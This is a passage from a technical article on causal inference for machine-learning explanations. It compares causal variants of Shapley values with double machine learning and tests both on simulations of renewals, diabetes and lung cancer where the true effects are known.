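This approach misses interactions. Consider a staircase light with a switch at each end, and code the switch positions X₁ and X₂ as +1 or −1. The light is on (Y = 1) when the positions match and off (Y = −1) when they differ, so Y = X₁X₂. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing one position says nothing about the light, and both switches score zero. Yet together they determine the light completely, and flipping either one always changes it. (Martin and Haufe use a product of two variables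 coded 0 and 1, but there each variable does predict the product by itself. If X₁ is 0 the product must be 0, and if X₁ is 1 it averages 1/2.)

Scoring features separately also fails to adjust for confounders, even when they have been measured. In the discount example, discounts would get a negative score although they raise renewals, because the score does not account for customers' need for the product.

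### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several researchers have modified the Shapley value to include causal knowledge. Their versions differ in whether they treat features as observed or as set by intervention, and in whether they explain the model's prediction or the real outcome.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional expectations of the ordinary version but average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph. They tested this on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it now got credit for the information it carries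 about the later features. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, and always guessing the more common answer would be right 76% of the time.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use interventions instead. The value of a set of features S is the average prediction when somebody sets those features to the patient's or customer's values:

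v(S) = E[f(X)|do(X_S = x_S)].

Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values can give different scores on a model that uses only one of two correlated features, f = βX₂, where the average of X₂ given X₁ is αX₁. The features could be correlated because X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₁, each affects the other, or both have a hidden common cause. Marginal Shapley values give X₁ a score of zero in all four cases, and conditional ones give it αβx₁/2 in all four. Causal Shapley values give it αβx₁/2 if X₁ affects X₂, including when the effects are mutual, and zero otherwise. The causal scores differ between cases only because the analyst has already specified which case is true.

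Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the prediction with the real outcome, so that v(S) = E[Y|do(X_S = x_S)]. They call the result the do-Shapley value and prove that it is the only measure that meets four requirements. Two of these are that a variable scores zero if setting it never changes the outcome, whatever the other variables are, and that the scores add up to the joint effect of all the features. The analyst needs a causal graph in which the outcome comes last, and the effects must be identified. The paper shows that they are identified if no hidden common cause, or chain of them, links a variable to one of its direct effects.

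Martin and Haufe's own measure, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), treats the feature it scores differently from the others. The other features form the context, and the analyst sets them from outside but only observes the feature itself. Its contribution in the context S is

E[Y|X, do(S)] − E[Y|do(S)].

Intervening to set a collider's value removes the arrows into it, so the intervention cannot create an association between the collider's causes. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph always scores zero.

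The table applies each version to the patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate and had a glucose reading of 135. The patient's predicted risk is 0.3%, which is 14.7 percentage points below the average of 15%. The scores are in percentage points and assume the best possible model.

| Version | Other features | Feature being scored | What it explains | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
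| Conditional Shapley | Observed | Observed | Prediction | −18.3 | +3.6 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Observed, causes first | Observed | Prediction | 0 | −14.7 |
| Causal Shapley | Set from outside | Set from outside | Prediction | −27.9 | +13.2 |
| do-Shapley | Set from outside | Set from outside | Outcome | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | Set from outside | Observed | Outcome | 0 | +3.6 |

Causal Shapley values make carbohydrate look even more protective than ordinary Shapley values do. They describe the model correctly, because a larger breakfast lowers the predicted risk at a fixed glucose level, but it does not change the patient's chance of having diabetes.

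Only the do-Shapley values match the two features' effects on diabetes, which are both zero. (Diabetes comes before glucose in the causal order, so the example falls outside the setting that Jung and colleagues define, but Martin and Haufe apply the formula anyway.) Martin and Haufe consider these zeros a weakness because glucose is relevant to a diagnosis, but zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know how to prevent diabetes.

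Asymmetric Shapley values handle the breakfast example well, but Martin and Haufe show that they treat causes and effects of the outcome inconsistently. If X affects Y through a mediator M, X comes first in the order and gets a score. If Y affects X through M, M comes before X, and X scores zero because it adds no information about Y beyond what M provides. Yet X could be equally informative about Y in both cases. Heskes and colleagues add that asymmetric Shapley values cannot distinguish features that affect each other from features that only share a hidden cause.

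cc-Shapley removes the false association for carbohydrate, but it still measures association for the feature being scored. Glucose gets +3.6 points even though changing it would not affect diabetes. If there is only one feature, there is no context to set, and the measure reduces to E[Y|X] − E[Y]. In the example with the correlation of 0.6, this is 0.6x both when X causes Y and when Y causes X. The third possibility, a hidden common cause, is one that Martin and Haufe exclude by assumption. Their scores also no longer add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average, since 0 and +3.6 do not make −14.7. The calculation is expensive as well, because the number of possible contexts doubles with each added feature.

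All four modified versions need causal knowledge from outside the observed distribution. According to the documentation of the R and Python package *shapr* (2025), users must enter at least a partial causal order for the features, and for causal Shapley values they must also state where there is confounding. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph and allows hidden confounders only if the effects remain identified. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) takes its causal model from subject knowledge or causal discovery.

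If the graph is wrong, the scores can be wrong without any sign of it in the data. If an analyst believed that carbohydrate affects glucose and that both affect diabetes, the do-Shapley values for the same patient would be −27.9 and +13.2 points instead of zero. That graph can reproduce the breakfast data exactly, although breakfast and diabetes would then be unrelated overall only by coincidence.

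## Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one feature, whereas Shapley values that use a causal graph score every feature at once. The analyst picks this feature, called the treatment, chooses controls for it, and uses machine learning only for two prediction tasks. A simple regression on the results then estimates the treatment's effect. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the general theory.

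The formulas below follow the usual notation for this method, in which D is the treatment and X stands for all the controls. The simplest version assumes a partially linear model:

Y = θD + f(X) + e

D = m(X) + v.

Here θ is the effect of raising D by one unit, which is the same for everyone. The functions f and m can have any shape. The error v averages zero at every value of X, and e averages zero at every combination of D and X. The assumption about e is this model's version of unconfoundedness.

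### Bias from regularisation

Estimating θ as the coefficient of D in a single predictive model fitted to D and X can leave omitted-variable bias when there are many controls. The analyst has to regularise the model, because otherwise the estimate of f would be too noisy to use. Regularisation shrinks the estimated effects of the controls, so the model only partly adjusts for them.

In the discount example, a high need for the product raises the renewal rate by 50 points and a discount raises it by 10. Suppose a penalty shrinks the coefficient of need to 40 points but leaves the discount's coefficient free. The share of high-need customers is 60 points lower among those with a discount, so the discount's coefficient becomes 10 + 10 × (−0.6) = 4 points. With renewals coded 1 and 0, the average squared error rises only from 0.190 to 0.192, so someone tuning the model for accuracy would barely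 notice. A penalty is unnecessary with one control and 1,000 customers, but with hundreds of controls, the same shrinkage can affect many of them at once.

More data reduce this bias, but not as fast as they narrow the confidence interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the error of a regularised model typically shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, while the interval's width shrinks at that rate. If the bias shrinks like n^(−1/4), sixteen times as much data halves the bias but cuts the interval's width to a quarter. The interval therefore becomes less likely to contain the true effect as the data grow.

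### The algorithm

Double machine learning adds a second prediction task, which is to predict the treatment.

1. Split the cases at random into equal parts, often five.
2. Set one part aside. On the rest, train one model, ℓ̂, to predict the outcome from the controls and another, m̂, to predict the treatment from the controls. Neither model has the treatment as an input.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside and record what they leave over, Ỹ = Y − ℓ̂(X) and D̃ = D − m̂(X).
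4. Do the same with each of the other parts, so that every case has leftovers from models trained without it.
5. Regress Ỹ on D̃ over all the cases. The estimate is θ̂ = ΣD̃Ỹ / ΣD̃².

This is partialling out with flexible models instead of linear ones. Cross-fitting means using separate data for steps 2 and 3 and rotating which part of the data each step uses.

The discount records are simple enough to do by hand. Among high-need customers, 82% renewed and 20% had a discount. Among low-need customers, 38% renewed and 80% had a discount. These averages are the best predictions from need alone. (With a single yes-or-no control, cross-fitting would change very little, so the table leaves it out.)

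| Customers | Number | Leftover discount | Leftover renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need, discount | 100 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 90% − 82% = 8 points |
| High need, no discount | 400 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 80% − 82% = −2 points |
| Low need, discount | 400 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 40% − 38% = 2 points |
| Low need, no discount | 100 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 30% − 38% = −8 points |

In every row, the leftover renewal rate is 10 points times the leftover discount, so the regression in step 5 gives the correct effect of 10 points.

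### Why errors in the helper models do less damage

In practice, the two helper models are never exact. Let ℓ(X) = E[Y|X], which equals θm(X) + f(X), and let Δℓ and Δm be the errors of the two fitted models, ℓ̂(X) − ℓ(X) and m̂(X) − m(X). The leftovers are then

D̃ = v − Δm

Ỹ = θv + e − Δℓ.

Substituting these into the formula for θ̂ gives

θ̂ − θ = average of (v − Δm)(e − Δℓ + θΔm) / average of D̃².

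Multiplying out the numerator gives four terms:

ve + v(θΔm − Δℓ) − eΔm + Δm(Δℓ − θΔm).

The first term is ordinary sampling noise. The second and third also average to zero if the models' errors for a case do not depend on that case's own v and e, because v and e average zero at every value of X. That leaves the last term, in which every part is a product of two model errors. If both models' errors become ten times smaller, this term becomes a hundred times smaller. In the single regularised model, the error in f is multiplied by D instead of by a second error, so the bias falls only in proportion to the error in f.

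The next table shows the difference for the discount records, assuming that regularisation makes each model miss the same share of the gap between high-need and low-need customers.

| Share of the gap missed | Single regularised model | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 40% | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| All of it | −20 | −20 |

If the models miss the whole gap, need might as well be missing from the data, and double machine learning has no advantage.

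Statisticians describe this property in terms of a score, a formula whose average is zero at the estimated θ. Double machine learning uses the score (Ỹ − θD̃)D̃, which is Neyman-orthogonal. This means that at the true values, the derivative of its average with respect to any error in the helper models is zero. The score of the single model is (Y − θD − f(X))D. If its estimate of f is off by Δf, the derivative is −E[Δf × D], which is generally not zero. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) compares this to ordinary omitted-variable bias, since any error in f that is correlated with the treatment biases the estimate.

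For a valid confidence interval, the product of the errors has to shrink faster than the sampling noise, which is of order n^(−1/2). This will happen if the typical error of each model shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so the helper models can be far less precise than the final estimate. The 95% interval is then

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(ΣD̃²r²) / ΣD̃²,

where r = Ỹ − θ̂D̃ is the residual of the last regression. It needs no extra allowance for errors in the helper models. For the discount records, the interval runs from 3.8 to 16.2 points.

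A very accurate model of the treatment can also make up for a poor model of the outcome. In a randomised experiment, the analyst knows the probability of treatment, so the treatment model's error, Δm, is zero, and the outcome model only has to improve with more data, however slowly.

### Why the helper models need separate data

The second term in the expansion, v(θΔm − Δℓ), averages to zero only if the models' errors are unrelated to v. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training cases, so its errors on those cases are related to v.

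Chernozhukov and colleagues built an artificial example in which overfitting is the only source of bias. For each training case, their outcome model predicts the true value plus a small fraction of the distance to that case's own outcome. The fraction shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so the model is excellent by the usual standards. When they used the same data to train the model and to estimate the effect, the estimates clustered well below the true effect. They then used cross-fitting, which trains on one half of the data, estimates on the other, swaps the halves and averages the two results, so that all the data contribute to the estimate. The new estimates centred on the true effect and had about the same spread as before.

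Another of their simulations isolates the benefit of the second prediction task. The function f was smooth and depended on only a few variables, which should suit a random forest. A forest that modelled only the outcome still gave estimates far above the true value. Adding a second forest to predict the treatment, on the same simulated data, gave estimates centred close to the true value.

Overfitting can severely bias the estimated effect. Ahrens and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with a true effect of zero and 200 instruments, only six of which affected the treatment. They first predicted the treatment from the instruments with boosted trees. Without cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37 and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

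Cross-fitting has a drawback in small samples because each helper model has fewer cases to learn from. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) examines data where observations are related along two dimensions, such as buyers and products. In its simulations with an effective sample size of 50, estimates were less biased without cross-fitting. With cross-fitting, the confidence intervals contained the true value slightly more often but were much wider.

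### Treatments with two values

The partially linear model assumes one effect for everyone. If effects vary, the regression of leftovers gives a weighted average, in which groups that almost always or almost never get the treatment count for little. For a yes-or-no treatment, analysts can instead estimate the ordinary average effect. One model, g(D, X), predicts the outcome from the treatment and the controls, and another, m(X), predicts the probability of treatment. The estimate is the average over all cases of

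g(1, X) − g(0, X) + D(Y − g(1, X))/m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0, X))/(1 − m(X)).

The first two terms are the outcome model's prediction of the effect. The remaining terms correct that prediction using the model's errors, giving more weight to people whose treatment status was unlikely.

Suppose the outcome model predicts that 80% of high-need customers with a discount will renew, when 90% do. It then estimates that discounts have no effect on this group. But each of the 100 high-need customers with a discount gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and their renewal rate is 10 points above the prediction. Averaged over all 500 high-need customers, the correction is 100 × 5 × 10/500 = 10 points, which equals the missing effect. If the model of who gets a discount puts the probability at 25% instead of 20%, the weight is 4 and the correction is 8 points. The remaining error of 2 points is again a product, a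 10-point error in the outcome model times a 20% error in the weights. The estimate is correct if either model is correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

Ahrens and colleagues tested this version on simulated data based on 9,915 American households. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension savings plan, and the true effect on a household's financial assets was $6,889. They used random forests and repeated the simulation 10,000 times.

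| Models used in the estimate | Cross-fitting | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Outcome only | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Probability of treatment only | No | $747 | 85.3% |
| Probability of treatment only | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Both | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Both (double machine learning) | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |

Using both models removed most of the bias here, and cross-fitting helped little without them. The first four rows even have an advantage in this comparison, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which an analyst with one data set would not know.

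### What the method leaves unrepaired

Double machine learning corrects the bias from regularisation and overfitting when the analyst has measured a sufficient set of controls, but it does not correct for a missing confounder. If a confounder U with coefficient γ is missing, e contains γU, and the product ve no longer averages zero. Dividing that average by the variance of v gives γ times the slope of U on v, which is the same omitted-variable bias as before.

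If the company had never recorded need, the best helper models would predict a 60% chance of renewal and a 50% chance of a discount for everybody. The estimate would be −20 points, with a 95% interval from −26 to −14, far from the true effect of +10. Better learners and more cross-fitting would not correct this error. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point about missing confounders, and Bach and colleagues leave them to a separate sensitivity analysis.

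The method also doesn't rank features, because it estimates one causal effect at a time and the right controls depend on the treatment. To estimate the effect of a discount, the company has to control for need. But need also influences who gets a discount, so the discount is a mediator for need, and controlling for it would leave out the part of need's effect that runs through discounts. With the discount held fixed, high need raises the renewal rate by 50 percentage points. The total effect is only 44 points (82% versus 38%), because the sales staff give fewer discounts to high-need customers.

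An analyst could still run the procedure once for each feature, with all the others as controls, and sort the results. For some features this would estimate only a direct effect, and for others it would control for a collider. In the breakfast example, it would again make a large breakfast look protective, and with enough patients the confidence interval around that false result would be very narrow. Even correct estimates would need a common scale before anyone could rank them, since a discount, a year of experience and a unit of blood sugar are not comparable changes.

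### Bad controls

Machine learning can handle hundreds of controls, but including every available variable to deal with confounding can do harm if a few of them are unsuitable. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested how much harm by simulating 1,000 cases with 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. They used a version of double machine learning called double selection, which runs one lasso to find predictors of the outcome and another to find predictors of the treatment, then enters every control that either lasso selected into an ordinary regression.

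When the relevant controls were confounders, double selection had no noticeable bias. A single lasso for the outcome was badly biased because it dropped confounders that were weakly related to the outcome but strongly related to the treatment.

They then replaced the confounders with two kinds of bad control. One is a collider, which affects nothing but shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome. The other is a mediator that shares a hidden cause with the outcome. The table gives the average bias. For the mediators, bias is measured against the treatment's direct effect.

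| Bad controls among the 100 | Colliders | Mediators with a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| 10 | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| 20 | −0.13 | −0.64 |
| 50 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

Predicting the treatment protects against regularisation bias, but it also makes the procedure more likely to select bad controls. With ten colliders, double selection usually picked all ten and the single lasso usually picked five, though the bias was −0.12 in both cases. The common rule of using only variables recorded before the treatment would exclude the mediators but not a collider that precedes the treatment.

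Hünermund and colleagues also estimated the gender pay gap in six waves of a US survey from 1981 to 2011. An earlier study by Blau and Kahn had deliberately left out marital status, because the same unmeasured factors may affect both marriage and work. With the original controls, double selection gave results close to those of ordinary regression. When the researchers added marital status and its interactions to the candidate controls, double selection selected them in every wave, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in the ordinary regression. This shows that adding one control can change the estimate, but we can't tell which estimate is right because the true gap is unknown.

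Hünermund and colleagues also object more broadly that the argument for using many controls is circular. Double machine learning assumes unconfoundedness, so its ability to handle many controls cannot justify that assumption. Developers of the method accept this. Ahrens and colleagues write that the method is useful only after the researcher has defined the effect and understood the assumptions that link it to the data. The estimator worked well in the simulations when it had the right controls, so the results are evidence against selecting controls automatically, not against the estimator. The size of the bias also depends on the strong links that the simulation gave to the hidden causes. Hünermund and colleagues recommend the method for a small set of controls that the analyst can defend one by one, where it can find the right curved relationships and interactions.

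### Poor overlap

All the information about θ comes from the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. If the controls predict the treatment almost perfectly, ΣD̃² is small, and dividing by it magnifies both the sampling noise and the product of the model errors.

Saco (2025), in *Finite-Sample Failures and Condition-Number Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, measures poor overlap with κ = n/ΣD̃², where D̃ is the part of the treatment that the covariates don't predict, and recommends reporting κ with every estimate. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should when κ was below 1, but only about 40% of the time in the worst cases. When overlap was poor, linear regression and the lasso tended to produce very wide intervals, which at least show the analyst that the estimate is imprecise. Random forests tended to produce biased estimates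 with intervals that missed the true effect too often.

The threshold of 1 does not apply to other data, because κ depends on the treatment's units. Recording a price in cents instead of dollars divides κ by 10,000. For a yes-or-no treatment, D̃² averages at most 0.25 when the model of the treatment is accurate, so κ is at least 4. For the discount records, κ is 6.25 even though the method works well. The share of the treatment's variation that the controls leave unexplained is easier to compare across studies.

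*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives an example of very poor overlap, using data that combine participants in a job-training programme with people from a general survey. In one run, 2,093 of the 2,675 predicted probabilities were so extreme that the software replaced them with a preset limit. The estimated average effect on earnings was −$1,284 with double machine learning and −$5,186 with targeted maximum likelihood, a closely related method that also used cross-fitting. The two methods should agree in large samples with good overlap.

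An analyst can drop cases that have no counterparts in the other group, but then the estimate applies only to the people who remain, and in these data it also depended on the cutoff for dropping cases. Leaving out controls that affect only the treatment, like the scholarship lottery, improves overlap without adding confounding and avoids bias amplification.

### The choice of learner

The theory requires accurate helper models but does not determine which learner will provide them. Sometimes the choice hardly matters, as when Chernozhukov and colleagues used survey data to estimate the effect of 401(k) eligibility on financial assets. They assumed that eligibility was as good as random among people with similar incomes and other characteristics. Without controls, eligible households had $19,559 more in financial assets. With the version of double machine learning for yes-or-no treatments,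 the lasso, trees, forests, boosting, neural networks and combinations of these methods all gave effects between about $6,800 and $8,100, with standard errors of roughly $1,200 to $1,500.

The learners disagreed much more when Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 tasks on Amazon's online labour market, MTurk. The treatment was the log of the payment, the outcome was the log of the time until workers had filled the task, and the controls included the text of the task description. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of boosted trees gave estimates from −0.06 to −0.04, and explained about 85% of the variation in the outcome and 74% of the variation in the treatment on held-out data. An estimate of −0.05 means that paying 10% more would fill a task about 0.5% sooner. Neural networks explained less than 4% of the variation in the outcome and less than 22% in the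 treatment, and produced the two most extreme estimates. Their standard errors were between 1.9 and 3.2, so the disagreement mostly reflects imprecision.

Accuracy on held-out data is the right test for a helper model because its task is prediction, and cross-fitting already produces the held-out predictions needed for the test. However, the test can't detect missing confounders. All the learners use the same controls, so they can produce very similar estimates that are all biased.

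Good accuracy also does not guarantee the n^(−1/4) rate. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches this rate with many controls unless the true functions have a simplifying structure, such as depending on only a few of the controls. Random forests with common default settings may converge too slowly.

In the February 2026 version of their introduction, they recommend trying a diverse set of learners, including plain linear or logistic regression, and reporting all the candidates with their held-out accuracy. Large disagreement among the candidates is a warning. An analyst can also combine the learners by stacking, which averages their predictions using weights chosen for accuracy on held-out data. For the MTurk tasks, the stacked estimate was −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020.

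They suggest five or ten parts for cross-fitting, or more if the sample is very small. Related cases should stay together, so they put all the tasks from one recruiter in the same part. They also advise repeating the analysis with different random splits and reporting the median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between splits. In a study of how going into hospital affects medical spending, one estimate used only 404 observations and ranged from $3,204 to $3,486 across five splits. That difference is about 30% of the standard error, too little to change the conclusion.

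Learners also have settings to tune, such as the depth of a tree. Tuning them on each training set keeps the held-out part fully separate but takes a lot of computing. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) cites evidence that tuning once on the whole sample may work about as well with much less computing, provided the analyst uses different random splits for tuning and for cross-fitting.

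## Simulations in which the true effects are known

With real data, nobody can check an estimated effect against the true one. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that generate the data, and so can find a feature's true effect by setting its value in the code, rerunning the program and seeing how the outcome changes. Setting the value this way is the intervention written as do(X=x).

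### Subscriber renewals

The discount example takes its scenario from a larger simulation by Dillon and colleagues. Their simulation generates 10,000 customers with eight recorded features: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. It also generates two variables that the analyst never sees: the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer ran into. Dillon and colleagues trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, to predict which customers would renew, and explained the model with SHAP.

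In the code, the log odds of renewal are

7 × (0.18 × need + 0.1 × economy + 0.05 × discount + 0.005 × sales calls + 0.015 × interactions + 0 × ad spend + other terms).

The table compares the true effects that follow from the code with the SHAP results for five of the features.

| Feature | True effect on the log odds | Effect according to SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.70 from the weakest to the strongest | About right |
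| Sales calls | +0.27 per call | Positive but too small |
| Discount | +0.18 from none to the largest (50%) | Negative |
| Ad spend | 0 | Positive |
| Bugs reported | 0 | Positive |

The three features with the highest average importance were discount, ad spend and bugs reported. Ad spend and bugs reported have no effect on renewals. Discounts slightly increase renewals, but the model associates them with fewer. A manager who treated these associations as causal would cut discounts, losing a few renewals, and buy more advertising without gaining any.

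SHAP shows the economy's effect correctly because the code draws that feature independently of every other variable. SHAP therefore can't attribute the effect to another feature, and no hidden variable can distort it.

Ad spend's importance is misleading even though all its confounders are measured. The code sets ad spend to between 90% and 99% of the customer's monthly usage, plus 1 or 2 if the customer upgraded recently. Heavy usage and a recent upgrade both make renewal more likely, so ad spend combines information about two causes in one number. Regularisation favours simple models, so XGBoost used ad spend in place of some of the real causes.

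With ad spend as the treatment and the other seven features as controls, double machine learning correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85, meaning that if there were no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time). The hidden need for the product did not bias this estimate, because it affects ad spend only through monthly usage, which is one of the controls.

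But the p-value alone would be weak evidence that the effect is zero. Once usage and the last upgrade are known, ad spend varies only through the random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. With exact helper models, the standard error would be about 0.3, so the test could easily miss an effect of 30 percentage points per unit of ad spend. Less accurate helper models would leave more variation in ad spend and give a narrower interval, but they could bias the estimate.

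The model gives sales calls too little credit because part of their effect passes through interactions, which is also a feature. Each call adds about 0.04 to the log odds directly, 0.11 by adding an interaction and 0.13 by increasing the customer's need for the product. The 0.11 is credited to interactions, which leaves at most about 0.16 of the total of 0.27 for sales calls. The two features also have a correlation of 0.94, so a regularised model can easily shift still more credit from one to the other. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as the only feature, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. Refitting this way works because nothing in the code causes both sales calls and renewals. Double machine learning would also miss part of the effect if interactions stayed among the controls.

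The estimate for discounts is biased by customers' need for the product, which is hidden from the model. Customers whose discount is 10 percentage points larger need the product about 0.65 standard deviations less, on average. Their lower need reduces their log odds of renewal by about 0.8, while the extra discount raises them by 0.035. The bias is therefore more than 20 times as large as the effect. Double machine learning, with the other seven features as controls, also estimated a large negative effect.

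The number of bugs reported has a similar problem. Customers who need the product are more likely to renew, and they also use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them. SHAP therefore shows bug reports raising the predicted chance of renewal, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one makes it slightly less likely.

Dillon and colleagues also charted how much the features overlap in the information they carry about renewals. Ad spend overlaps heavily with usage and the last upgrade, which is a useful warning that it may be confounded. Discounts and the economy are both fairly independent of the other recorded features, so only someone who knows how the sales staff decide on discounts could tell from the chart that discounts are confounded and the economy is not.

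### Controlling when in doubt

Someone estimating the effect of ad spend should control for usage, but someone estimating the total effect of sales calls should not control for interactions. The data look much the same in both cases because they show only that two features overlap. Dillon and colleagues argue that an analyst who does not know the causal graph is generally safer controlling for the second feature, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing one tends to make a nonexistent effect appear.

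This fairly describes mediators like interactions, but controlling for a collider can also make an effect appear where none exists, as with blood glucose in the breakfast example.

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a case where the advice would fail. The task was to predict lung cancer from smoking and diet. Financial hardship, which was not an input to the models, influenced both smoking and diet. Another feature, lung volume, was a collider. They trained a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, each with and without lung volume.

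On new data of the same kind, the models with lung volume were slightly more accurate. Pichler and Hartig then simulated a clinical trial that treated participants' lung volume and gave them financial support, so that neither their lung volume nor their finances were still related to smoking. There, the models without lung volume predicted better, because including it had biased the estimated effect of smoking. The random forest with lung volume did better than the other two models that included it, probably because two of its biases happened to offset each other. An analyst who controlled for lung volume to be safe would have estimated the effect of smoking less accurately, but would have seen better predictions on new data of the same kind and might have taken them as support for the choice.

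The advice is therefore reasonable only if the analyst has grounds, from knowledge of the subject, to think the doubtful feature is not a collider.

### Which algorithms separate correlated features

The lung cancer example was part of a broader test of whether ordinary predictive models can recover causal effects when the analyst has chosen the right features. Pichler and Hartig estimate a feature's effect from any fitted model by raising the feature by a small amount for each case, dividing the change in the prediction by that amount, and averaging over the cases. For a linear regression, this average is the feature's coefficient.

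In their main simulation, each data set had 1,000 cases and five features, and the outcome was

Y = X₁ + X₃ + noise.

X₂ had no effect, but its correlation with X₁ was 0.9. Linear regression estimated both effects correctly. The other algorithms differed in how much of X₁'s effect they attributed to X₂.

The random forest moved the most. Each split uses only a random selection of the features, and X₂ stands in for X₁ whenever X₁ is not selected. This is omitted-variable bias inside the algorithm, since X₂ would have a coefficient of 0.9 in a linear model without X₁. Boosted trees and the elastic net, a regression that combines the lasso and ridge penalties, moved less.

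A neural network without regularisation was almost unbiased. When Pichler and Hartig added dropout, a common form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, its bias became similar to that of the forest and the elastic net. When they raised the correlation to 0.99, even the network without dropout could not separate the two features as well as linear regression did.

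The amount of training also affects the bias. Boosting builds a model in many small steps, each of which fits the error left by the previous steps. In a linear version with two correlated causes, the stronger cause at first absorbed the effect of the weaker one, as if the weaker one had been omitted. Later steps gradually reversed this, and the final estimates were correct. Both boosting and neural networks needed far more steps to separate the features than to predict well. Analysts usually stop training when held-out accuracy stops improving, as Dillon and colleagues did with XGBoost, so they may stop before the model has corrected its early bias.

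Pichler and Hartig also tried a harder problem, with 100 weakly correlated features and only 50, 100 or 600 cases. Bias increased as the sample shrank and was again largest for the random forest. They tested 1,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm and found that the best settings for prediction differed only slightly from the best settings for estimating effects. This is reassuring because an analyst with real data can tune a model only for prediction.

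They conclude that choosing features with a causal graph matters much more than tuning. Their results support this for the cases they simulated, but most of the true effects were linear, which suits linear regression and the elastic net. The researchers also knew the causal graph because they had written it.

### Rankings when nothing is missing

Correlations much weaker than 0.9 can also disturb a ranking. Cickovic and Serafino tested this in *Explainability in machine learning*, published on the Bank of England's staff blog in June 2026. They generated two kinds of data set, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one kind, the features were independent. In the other, the median absolute correlation between pairs of features was about 0.20, and a few pairs were more strongly correlated, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was always a weighted sum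 of the features plus noise.

They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They then ranked the features using SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's output for similar cases. Finally, they compared each ranking of the top ten features with the order of the true coefficients, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

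With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest true effects dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

Omitted variables cannot explain this result, because the models had all 50 features. But the result also depends on whether it is fair to judge importance scores against the true coefficients. If the features do not affect one another, a coefficient is the effect of raising a feature by one unit, which is what someone deciding what to change needs to know. An importance score also depends on how much the feature varies. In a linear model, permutation importance is 2β² Var(X), so a feature with a coefficient of 3 and a standard deviation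 of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2. Even a perfect model would rank these two features in the opposite order from their coefficients. The comparison is therefore fair only if all the features vary by about the same amount.

If they do, correlation should not affect the permutation ranking of a perfect linear model, because the formula does not include correlation. The same is true of marginal SHAP. Any disagreement must then come from the models, which did not recover the true equation. A random forest that has moved part of X₁'s effect to X₂ does depend on X₂, so a high score for X₂ describes that forest correctly.

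Cickovic and Serafino conclude more broadly that these methods make it harder to identify what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment does not test this, because it compares the rankings with the equation that generated the data, not with what the models do. It does show that a ranking can be a poor guide to effects even when no variable is missing and the true relationship is as simple as possible.

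They suggest reporting importance for groups of correlated features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, instead of for single features.

### Explanations as evidence in business research

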